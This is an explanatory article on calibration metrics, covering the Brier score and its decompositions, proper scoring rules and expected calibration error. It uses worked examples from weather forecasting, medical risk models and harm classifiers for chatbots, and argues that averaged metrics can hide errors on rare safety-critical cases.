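# Expected calibration error and the Brier score: how they measure calibration, and what they miss on rare safety-critical cases

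## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage the forecaster uses. The idea comes from meteorology but now applies to anything that attaches probabilities to its output, including medical risk calculators, spam filters and the classifiers that screen chatbot requests for harm. People usually measure calibration with two numbers. The Brier score, from 1950, is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, and expected calibration error (ECE), from 2015, is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency. Both are averages over a whole test set, and in safety work the cases that matter most are often a tiny part of that set.

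### From a forecast to a frequency

Some predictions are about events that either happen or do not, such as rain tomorrow, a patient having a heart attack within ten years, or a request being harmful. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The base rate is the share of all cases with outcome 1, so 200 harmful requests among 10,000 make a base rate of 2%. The stated probability is a number between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone knows the outcome.

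A single outcome cannot show whether a predicted probability was right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a predicted probability of 0.7, which is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. But if ten events are each given a probability of 0.7 and seven of them happen, the prediction matches the observed frequency exactly. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a passage that the UK Met Office used to explain its forecasts in a similar way. A dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

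To state this exactly, write X for the input, f(X) for the probability the model gives it, and Y for the outcome. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever gives,

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v.

The left-hand side averages the outcomes over all the inputs that receive the same number v. Since outcomes are 1 or 0, that average is the share of those inputs for which the event happened, and the condition is that this share equals v.

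Calibration depends only on the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, not on anything else about the inputs, so it is a weaker condition than it sounds. A calibrated model may give 0.7 to both an easy case and a hard one, and a user cannot tell from calibration alone which to trust (*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, 2025). Gopalan and Hu note that one forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, and both can be perfectly calibrated, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of other days. A stricter condition would require a correct probability for every possible combination of input features, a goal that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call utopian in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models.

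Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency (vertical axis) against stated probability (horizontal axis). Most models rarely give the same probability twice, so there are too few cases at exactly 0.7, for example, to measure how often the event occurred. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, describe the standard solution, which is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, pool the cases whose probabilities fall in the same bin, and plot one point per bin. A point on the diagonal means that the stated probabilities in that bin matched the observed frequency, a point below it means they were too high, and a point above it means they were too low.

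This kind of counting predates the diagram. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into bins ten percentage points wide. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. It followed 6 of the 18 between 30% and 39%, or 33%, which is about right. With so few forecasts in each bin, one more wet day would have changed either percentage considerably. The same caution applies to a modern example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, who plot rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. They divide 92 days among ten bins, and a histogram under the diagram shows that some bins contain few days.

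### Calibration, accuracy and telling cases apart

A forecaster who knows only the base rate and predicts it for every case is perfectly calibrated, because all cases get the same predicted probability and the event happens exactly that often among them. But the forecasts give no information about how one case differs from another. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) uses this example to show that calibration is a relatively weak property.

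Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, and three classifiers each estimate the probability that each request is harmful.

| Classifier | Probabilities it gives | Share harmful at each probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 to all 10,000 | 2% |
| B | 0.30 to the 200 harmful requests, 0.10 to the 9,800 harmless ones | 100% and 0% |
| C | 0.11 to 1,000 requests, 0.01 to the other 9,000 | 11% and 1% |

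If the operator blocks whatever scores above 0.5, none of the three blocks anything and all three are 98% accurate, so accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, does not distinguish them. A is calibrated but does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. B separates them perfectly, scoring every harmful request above every harmless one, but its probabilities are badly wrong. C is calibrated and partly separates them. Statisticians use the term discrimination for the ability to give higher scores to cases where the event happens. They usually measure it with the area under a curve (AUC), which depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but can ruin calibration.

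A classifier can also have the highest possible accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes one that always picks the likelier answer and gives it a probability of 1. If the likelier answer is right only 60% of the time, the stated probability is 40 percentage points too high.

In practice, too, the best-calibrated model may not be the most accurate. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave general-purpose language models and dedicated moderation models the same items from seven safety benchmarks and asked whether to flag each item as unsafe. Among the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items, far more than any other. The most accurate of the five, Gemma-2-9B, had an ECE of 0.168. Hu then rescaled each general-purpose model's probabilities with a single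 fitted number. This reduced calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0 without changing any decision or the order of the items by confidence. A model's calibration can therefore improve a lot without the model getting any better at the task. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the same mismatch among guard models, which are classifiers built to screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe content, but their confidence was less reliable.

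### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

Reports on a classifier's calibration do not always specify which of two probabilities they evaluate. One is the probability of the event, "this request is harmful". The other is confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its chosen answer being correct. If the probability of harm is 0.1, the classifier answers "harmless" with confidence 0.9. Hu derives both from the same pair of numbers. Option A is to flag the item and option B is to leave it, so P(A) is the probability of the event and the larger of P(A) and P(B) is the confidence. The word "confidence" is also used loosely. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation describes its moderation model's scores as the model's "confidence" that an input contains, say, violence. Such a score is the probability of an event, since it can be close to 0 when confidence in the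 chosen answer is high.

With two possible answers, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the left half of a confidence diagram is empty. Confidence can also be calibrated when the probability of harm is not. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of harm of 0.2 to 100 requests and 0.8 to another 100, and that 30 of the first hundred and 90 of the second turn out to be harmful. The probability of harm is ten points too low in both groups. But the classifier's confidence is 0.8 for all 200 requests, and it is right on 70 of the first hundred and 90 of the second, or 80% overall. Its confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it understates harm in both groups. If the event probabilities are calibrated, then with two answers the confidence must be too. This makes the event probability the stricter test, and it is also the more relevant one for anyone concerned about harm in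 particular.

When a model chooses among more than two answers, averaging can hide larger errors. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine two equally common types of patient. A model diagnoses the first type with disease 1 and the second with disease 2, each time with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Average accuracy is 60%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is wrong for every patient. They found a milder version of this in an ordinary image classifier. Among pictures classified with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched confidence almost exactly, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the model chose one of the ten classes and about 0.9 when it chose another. Their remedy is to check confidence separately for each answer the model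 gives, since a patient diagnosed with disease 1 wants to know how often that particular diagnosis is right.

### Why thresholds need calibrated numbers

Much of the practical case for calibration concerns thresholds. An operator blocks every request whose probability of harm reaches a threshold, or sends such requests to a person. Gopalan and Hu work out the best threshold for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose blocking a harmless request incurs a loss of 0.1 and allowing a harmful one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) from blocking and 0.9 × p from allowing. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the operator should block at 0.1 and above. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. This is the best rule for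 any calibrated score, even a fairly uninformative one, if the operator has no other information about the request.

This rule can perform very badly on an uncalibrated score. At a threshold of 0.1, classifier A from the table blocks nothing and lets 200 harmful requests through, for a total loss of 180. C blocks 1,000 requests, 890 of them harmless, and misses 90 harmful ones, for a loss of 170. B separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but at this threshold it blocks all 10,000, for a loss of 980. A threshold of 0.2 would reduce B's loss to zero, but the operator would need cases with known outcomes to discover that. With a calibrated score, the operator doesn't have to search for a threshold, even when the losses assigned to errors change.

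Van Calster and colleagues describe two British models of ten-year heart risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, that had nearly the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776) in a study of 2 million people. At the customary threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham was marginally better at ranking patients, but it would select nearly twice as many men because it overestimated their risk.

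Companies that sell access to language models offer thresholds of this kind to developers. In the Gemini API, a developer can choose to block content with a high, medium or even low probability of being unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* warns that the filter acts on this probability and not on how severe the harm would be, so developers have to set a lower threshold themselves where a miss would be worse. OpenAI suggests using its scores for routing and human-review queues, and cautions that policies built on them may need recalibration as the underlying model changes. Its 2024 announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, presented the scores as calibrated to reflect likelihood. But OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives no calibration figures. It lists a ranking measure for each category of harm, from 0.637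 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, which doesn't tell a developer what share of the requests that score 0.1 are harmful.

Setting a useful threshold also requires scores that are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless traffic, the model retained only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

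Some decisions do not need calibration. If reviewers can read 100 requests a day, the operator sends them the 100 with the highest scores, and only the order of the scores matters. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will finish high school on time. Its probabilities do not match the graduation rates, but the pupils it places in the "high risk" category graduate less often than the others, which may be all a school needs to decide whom to help first.

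When a cut-off decides which cases go to a human reviewer, it matters whether it applies to event probability or to confidence. Hu found that sending the items each model was least confident about to people lowered the error rate on the rest for every model. But a model that gives a request a 4% probability of harm is 96% confident that it is harmless, so a confidence cut-off would not send it to a reviewer. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the probability of harm is 1%, and the same request should go to a reviewer.

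### Two kinds of rare case

A rare safety-critical case can be a rare outcome, such as the one request in 10,000 that comes from someone actually trying to build a weapon. It can also belong to a rare kind of input, a group of cases that share some feature, such as requests in a language with little training data, whether or not harm is common among them. The two can overlap, but they need different checks because an operator can identify the requests in a given language before knowing which of them turn out to be harmful.

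Calibration measured on a test set where harm is common may not carry over to ordinary traffic, where harm is rare. Hu, for example, balanced the test items so that about half were harmful, because a model that flags everything would look strong on a set of mostly harmful items. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues note that a medical model developed where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where it is less common.

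Pooling all inputs can hide large calibration errors on rare kinds of input. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much. Suppose such patients are 1% of the total, and the model gives them a 5% risk when 45% of them fall ill. This 40-point error adds at most 0.4 of a percentage point to the average gap over all patients, and may add nothing if an opposite error elsewhere in the same bin cancels it. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that reveals such cancellation by splitting each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible. This variant is uncommon, partly because it requires the features of each input as well as the scores.

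## The Brier score and its parts (1950 to 2009)

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score best and issuing it, even if they expected something else. Brier remarked that this was often easier than analysing the weather. If forecasters are graded on how often a plain "rain" or "no rain" turns out right, and it rains on three days in ten, someone who knows nothing about the coming weather can score 70% by saying "no rain" every day. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of rain tomorrow also does best to say "no rain", so the public never hears about the 40%. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to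 hide their real view, and he thought he had one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

Each occasion ends in one of several classes, such as rain and no rain. Write f_ij for the probability that the forecaster gives to class j on occasion i, and let E_ij be 1 if class j is what happened and 0 if it is not. Over n occasions, Brier's score is

P = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j (f_ij − E_ij)².

If the forecast is 70% rain and 30% no rain, and it rains, that day contributes (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. With only two classes the two squared errors are always equal, so later writers dropped one of them. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is now usually

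(1/n) Σ_i (q_i − y_i)²,

where q_i is the stated probability of the event and y_i is the outcome, 1 or 0. This version runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of Brier's original figure.

Brier illustrated his formula with ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19 (0.095 on today's scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to state 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. Such a forecaster would not know in advance how often it would rain, so in practice they would state the long-run average for the season. If that were 0.2, the score would be 0.44. The 0.02 difference is the credit for seeing that the period would be wetter than usual. Saying "no rain" with certainty all ten times would score 0.60, although it is the best strategy under the percentage-correct scheme for a forecaster with no skill.

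He also checked a longer series of 85 forecasts for calibration, by the kind of counting that Hallenbeck had used in 1920.

| Stated probability of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.50 |

Rain was more frequent where the stated probability was higher, so the forecasts were informative. But in every band except the lowest, it rained less often than even the smallest probability in the band. The bands average 17 forecasts each, so the individual figures are rough, but the errors are all in the same direction. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, which people now call recalibration. He added that good agreement between the two columns would not be enough to make forecasts useful, because the most useful ones are near 0 or 1. He observed that his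 score depended on both agreement and closeness to 0 or 1, but he did not have a formula that separated them.

### Why an honest forecast has the best expected score

Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the squared error is q². The expected score is therefore

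p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the event, not on the forecast. The term (q − p)² is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so only a forecast of the true probability gives the lowest expected score. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasting the true probability always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if, as here, no other forecast does as well.

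The argument also works if p is the forecaster's own belief instead of the true probability. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects the best score from saying 70%, which removes the motive for hedging. But this holds only on average, because on any one rainy day a forecaster who said 100% gets a better score than one who said 70%.

A note from 1986, *Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system*, starts from a question someone had asked its author about rain forecasts: "Why square anything?" If the score were the plain distance between q and the outcome, its expected value would be

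p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

The expected absolute error changes linearly with q, so its lowest point is at q = 0 or q = 1. For an event with a 30% chance, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has 0.30. Kolassa makes the same point in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, explaining that forecasters scored on absolute error do best by always stating 0 or 1, which loses the nuance that makes probabilities useful. Hoessly (2025) shows in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* that at p = 0.5 the line is flat, so every forecast has the same expected score.

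Whether a score is proper matters for computer models as well as people, even though a model has no motive to hedge. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, recounts that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s mostly thought of scores as a way to reward human experts for stating their probabilities, and that others later applied the same scores to computer forecasts. The psychologist J. Frank Yates argued that a score need not be proper if its only use is to summarise how well a finished set of forecasts matched events. But developers usually also use the score to train models or choose between them. If they train a model to minimise absolute error, training pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, just as the incentive would push a person. If they use absolute error to choose between two finished models, one that assigns 0 to every event with a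 30% chance will beat one that assigns 0.3.

### The log score and confident errors

The Brier score is not the only strictly proper rule. Its main rival is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over cases. Lower is again better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected log score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

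The derivative of this expression with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the only minimum is at q = p.

Both scores therefore favour honesty, but they differ greatly in how they treat confident errors. Here is what each assigns to a single event that happens:

| Stated probability of the event | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|
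| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

For a harmful request, the squared error hardly changes once the stated probability of harm is below 0.01, so a filter that gave a probability of 1% gets nearly the same penalty as one that gave one in a million. The log score grows by 2.3 each time the stated probability falls by a factor of ten, without limit.

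The two scores also differ when there are more than two possible outcomes, because the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, while the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability was spread. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which six people forecast a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One gives 55% to a Brazilian win and 45% to a draw. Another gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a defeat. The first forecast has the better log score (0.60 against 0.69, with the sign reversed so that lower is better). Its Brier score is slightly worse (0.20 against 0.19, on a 0-to-1 scale), because it put all the remaining probability on one wrong outcome, while the other forecast spread it over two. This cannot happen with yes-or-no events, where the probability of one outcome fixes that of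 the other.

The Brier and log scores can still disagree about yes-or-no events when averaged over many of them. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, objected that the Brier score gives counterintuitive results in simple idealised cases, and advocated a different measure. Hoessly describes a case of this kind, in which an event has a true probability of 10%, one model says it will never happen, and another gives it 25%. The first model has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125, because the score penalises an error of 10 points less than an error of 15 points, whatever the direction. Many people would prefer the second model, especially if the event is a disaster. The second model also has the better expected log score, about 0.40 against infinity for the first.

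That sensitivity can also be a drawback. If a filter gives one harmful request among 10,000 a probability of exactly zero, its average log score is infinite, however well it handled the other 9,999. The same request adds only 0.0001 to its Brier score. An operator may want an infinite penalty for a real miss, but a harmless request mislabelled as harmful would have the same effect if the filter gave it a probability of zero.

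### Murphy's partition

Brier had noticed that his score mixed calibration with something else. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, separated the two exactly. His derivation was long and partly geometrical, but the algebra from the proof of propriety gives the same result in a few lines.

Sort the N cases into groups, so that all the cases in group k have the same stated probability P_k. Let w_k be the group's share of all cases, o_k the observed frequency of the event in the group, and ō the base rate over all cases. Within a group, a share o_k of the cases has a squared error of (1 − P_k)² and the rest have P_k². By the same steps as before, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability, the average squared error in the group is

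(P_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

Averaging over groups gives Σ w_k (P_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k). The second sum equals ō − Σ w_k o_k², because the group frequencies average to the base rate. The variance of the group frequencies around the base rate is Σ w_k (o_k − ō)² = Σ w_k o_k² − ō². Substituting one into the other gives Murphy's partition:

Brier score = Σ w_k (P_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

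The three parts are the reliability term, the resolution and the uncertainty. The reliability term is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better, despite the name, and a calibrated forecaster gets zero. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency in each group is from the base rate. Higher resolution lowers the score, and a forecaster who always gives the same probability has zero resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster who faces the same cases.

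For example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 in 60 forecasts, and the event happens in 18 of them, or 30%. In another 40 forecasts the probability is 0.7, and the event happens in 24, or 60%. The base rate across all 100 forecasts is 42%.

- Reliability term: 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.010
- Resolution: 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.42)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.42)² = 0.0216
- Uncertainty: 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436

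The Brier score is 0.010 − 0.0216 + 0.2436 = 0.232. The low forecasts were ten points too low and the high forecasts ten points too high. Because the formula squares each gap, the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more practical way to read these numbers, as differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts. The forecasts as issued score 0.232. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it, so that 0.2 becomes 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.6, lowers the score to 0.222. The difference, 0.010, is the reliability term, which is how much recalibration could improve the score. A constant forecast of the base rate scores 0.2436, which is the uncertainty term. Resolution is the difference between 0.2436 and 0.222, or 0.0216, which is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve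 on the base rate. This forecaster lost nearly half of that improvement through miscalibration.

The partition also explains something odd about classifiers A, B and C from the previous section, which screened chatbot requests for harm.

| Classifier | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| B | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
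| C | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0196 | 0.0187 |

A and B have the same Brier score, although A gives every request the same probability and B never ranks a harmless request above a harmful one. B's miscalibration raises its score by as much as its perfect separation lowers it. An operator who saw only the last column would choose C, but after recalibration B would have a score of zero, by far the best of the three.

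Breaking the reliability term down by forecast group can also reveal errors that the total hides. Kolassa works through 64 forecasts that use only the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The Brier score is 0.199, with a reliability term of 0.012, a resolution of 0.061 and an uncertainty of 0.249. Eight of the forecasts had a probability of 0, and the event happened in two of those cases. This group is an eighth of the data but accounts for about two thirds of the reliability term. The total of 0.012 still looks small, and it doesn't show that the event happened in a quarter of the cases where it was forecast to be impossible. Those two cases would have made the average log score infinite.

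Comparing a model with a base-rate forecast is a convention, and Siegert thinks it is often a poor one. If the outcomes follow a season or a trend, anyone could use that pattern without a sophisticated model, so comparing the model with a flat average makes it look more useful than it is. He tested this on 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a relative of the Brier score that applies to quantities instead of events. The same forecasts, with the same errors, had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature.

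### The same split for every proper score

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score has a partition like the Brier score's, for any finite number of possible outcomes. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had published the result for yes-or-no events in 1982, but few atmospheric scientists knew of it, and Bröcker himself came across it only while preparing his paper. For years many meteorologists had regarded the partition as a special advantage of the Brier score, and Bröcker suggests that this explains much of the score's popularity.

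His argument needs two quantities. The entropy of a probability is the expected score of someone who states it when it is true. The divergence between a stated and a true probability is the extra expected penalty for stating the wrong one, and strict propriety guarantees that it is positive unless the two are equal. For the Brier score, the proof of propriety has already supplied both: the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (q − p)². In general,

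expected score = average divergence of the stated probabilities from the frequencies that follow them − average divergence of the base rate from those frequencies + entropy of the base rate.

These are again a reliability term, a resolution term and an uncertainty term. For the 100 forecasts above, the log score is 0.662, with a reliability term of 0.026, a resolution of 0.045 and an uncertainty of 0.680 (the parts do not quite add up because of rounding). Both groups of forecasts were ten points off, so the Brier score penalizes the error equally in each case. The log score penalizes stating 0.2 when the frequency is 0.3 about a quarter more per case than stating 0.7 when it is 0.6, because an error of a given size adds a larger penalty near 0 or 1.

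Bröcker also proved that a forecaster with at least as much information as another has at least as high a resolution on every proper score. She has at least as much information if she could statistically imitate the other's forecasts by adding random noise to her own. Her total score may still be worse if she is badly calibrated. If neither forecaster could imitate the other, the ranking of two imperfect forecasters may depend on which proper score is used, even though no proper score rewards hedging.

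### What happens when forecasts are binned

Murphy's formula is exact only if each group contains a single stated probability. A weather forecaster who uses multiples of 10% meets this condition. But if a classifier never gives the same probability twice, each case forms its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. The reliability term then equals the entire Brier score, however good the classifier is. Analysts therefore sort the probabilities into bins, as in a reliability diagram, and use the mean stated probability of each bin in place of P_k.

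In 2008 Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the three parts then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two more terms are needed to make up the difference:

Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty + V − C.

V is the variance of the stated probabilities within their bins, averaged over all cases. C is twice the within-bin covariance between stated probabilities and outcomes. It is positive when the event follows the higher forecasts in a bin more often than the lower ones, and pooling the forecasts discards that information.

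As an extreme case, suppose all 100 forecasts from the example go into one bin. The forecasts that were too low now cancel the ones that were too high. The mean stated probability is 0.40 and the event happened 42% of the time, so the reliability term drops from 0.010 to 0.0004. Resolution is zero because there is only one bin. The three usual terms add up to 0.2440, but the Brier score is still 0.232. Adding V (0.060) and subtracting C (0.072) accounts for the difference.

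Stephenson and colleagues measured the size of the problem on seasonal forecasts of sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific from seven climate models. The event was an above-normal temperature, which occurred in about half of the 4,928 cases (56 locations on 88 dates). The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. With few bins, the sum of the three usual parts was up to 25% too high. The extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer and shrank as the number of bins grew. The reliability and resolution terms both tended to rise with the number of bins, so their values depended on the binning as well as the forecasts.

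Researchers disagree on where the extra terms belong, so two analysts can compute the same Brier score for a model and publish different figures for its calibration. Stephenson and colleagues add the terms to the resolution, arguing that no simple recalibration of the probabilities could remove them. Siegert's method of subtracting scores puts them into the reliability term. In the one-bin example, his method gives a reliability term of −0.0116, because replacing every forecast with 0.42 makes the score worse. In such a case, he advises concluding that this recalibration is useless, leaving the forecasts alone and setting the term to zero. Either way, an analyst with one bin would report almost no miscalibration in forecasts that were all ten points off.

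### A low score need not mean good calibration

Readers often see only the total Brier score. Hoessly lists five ways medical researchers misread it, most of which come from forgetting that it includes uncertainty no forecaster can remove.

A model that states every patient's true risk can still score above zero. If a patient's true risk is 10% and the model states exactly 10%, that patient contributes 0.09 to the score on average. A model scores zero only if it states 0 or 1 for every patient and is always right. Hoessly notes that in medicine, a score of zero is more likely to be a sign of overfitting or a mistake in the data than of a perfect model.

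This makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. To show this, Hoessly fitted one model of osteoporosis and one of smoking to data from a US health survey, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26.3% smoked. Hoessly then treated the models' outputs as the true risks and simulated outcomes from them 5,000 times. One set of forecasts matched the true risks exactly, and another added ten percentage points to each. The last column below gives the score for always forecasting the base rate.

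| Condition | True risks stated | Ten points added | Base rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| Smoking | 0.168 | 0.178 | 0.194 |

The biased osteoporosis model scores 0.064 and the perfect smoking model 0.168, even though the osteoporosis model predicts an average risk of about 17% for a condition that 7% of people have. Its score is low because osteoporosis is uncommon, and it is hardly better than the score from predicting 7% for everybody. The formulas show why the true risks affect these scores much more than the prediction errors do. Predicting a risk ten percentage points too high worsens the expected score by 0.01, whatever the true risk. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts it perfectly both times, the expected score worsens by 0.07.

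Brier scores are comparable only for models tested on the same cases, even if two datasets have the same base rate. One group of patients might all have a 50% risk of an event, while in another group half have a 1% risk and half have a 99% risk. The event is equally common in both groups, but forecasts that gave each patient's true risk would score 0.25 in the first and about 0.01 in the second.

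Even on the same cases, the total score does not show the direction of the errors. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast gave a median score of 0.176, and so did adding or subtracting ten points at random. But the average stated risk was 9.5 points too high after the uniform shift and correct after the random changes. For someone who acts whenever the risk passes a threshold, a uniform shift is a very different problem from random noise, and it is much easier to correct.

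A useful model can also score close to the base rate. If most patients have similar risks, even perfect forecasts score only slightly better than forecasting the average risk for everyone. In the simulation, the improvement for osteoporosis was only about 0.011. In a small sample, chance can hide the improvement altogether. When the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 20%, perfect forecasts for 300 patients scored worse than the base rate in 6% of the runs. For smoking, again with 300 patients, 95% of the perfect model's scores fell between 0.145 and 0.191, and 95% of the biased model's fell between 0.161 and 0.196. If two teams each tested one of these models on a different set of 300 patients, they could easily conclude that the biased one was better. Samples of this size are not unusual. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter had about 350 cases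 or fewer.

None of this contradicts the proof that the Brier score is proper. If two models are scored on the same large enough set of cases, the one whose probabilities are closer to the true probabilities in mean square will have the better score. Hoessly recommends using the Brier score for that comparison and reporting a separate measure of calibration with it.

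## Expected calibration error and how it differs from the Brier score (2015 to 2017)

Machine-learning researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) alongside the Brier score. ECE is probably popular partly because it is an average distance in percentage points, so an ECE of 6% is easier to interpret than a Brier reliability term of 0.0036.

### How to compute it

To find the ECE of a classifier's confidence, an analyst needs a test set with known answers and follows these steps:

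1. For each case, record the classifier's answer, its confidence in that answer, and whether the answer was right.
2. Divide the range of possible confidences into bins, and put each case in the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, work out the mean confidence and the accuracy.
4. Subtract the accuracy from the mean confidence to get the calibration gap, and drop any minus sign.
5. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results.

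As a formula,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m, n is the number of cases in total, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Here is the calculation for 1,000 predictions in five bins:

| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.0050 |
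| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.62 | +0.03 | 0.0045 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.78 | +0.08 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.90 | +0.06 | 0.0180 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.0575, or 5.75%. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other four. With the signs kept, the lowest bin would offset part of the rest and the total would be 4.75%, which is the mean confidence over all cases (80.55%) minus the overall accuracy (75.8%). Dropping the signs prevents bins from cancelling each other, but errors within a bin can still cancel because the analyst averages the cases before taking the distance.

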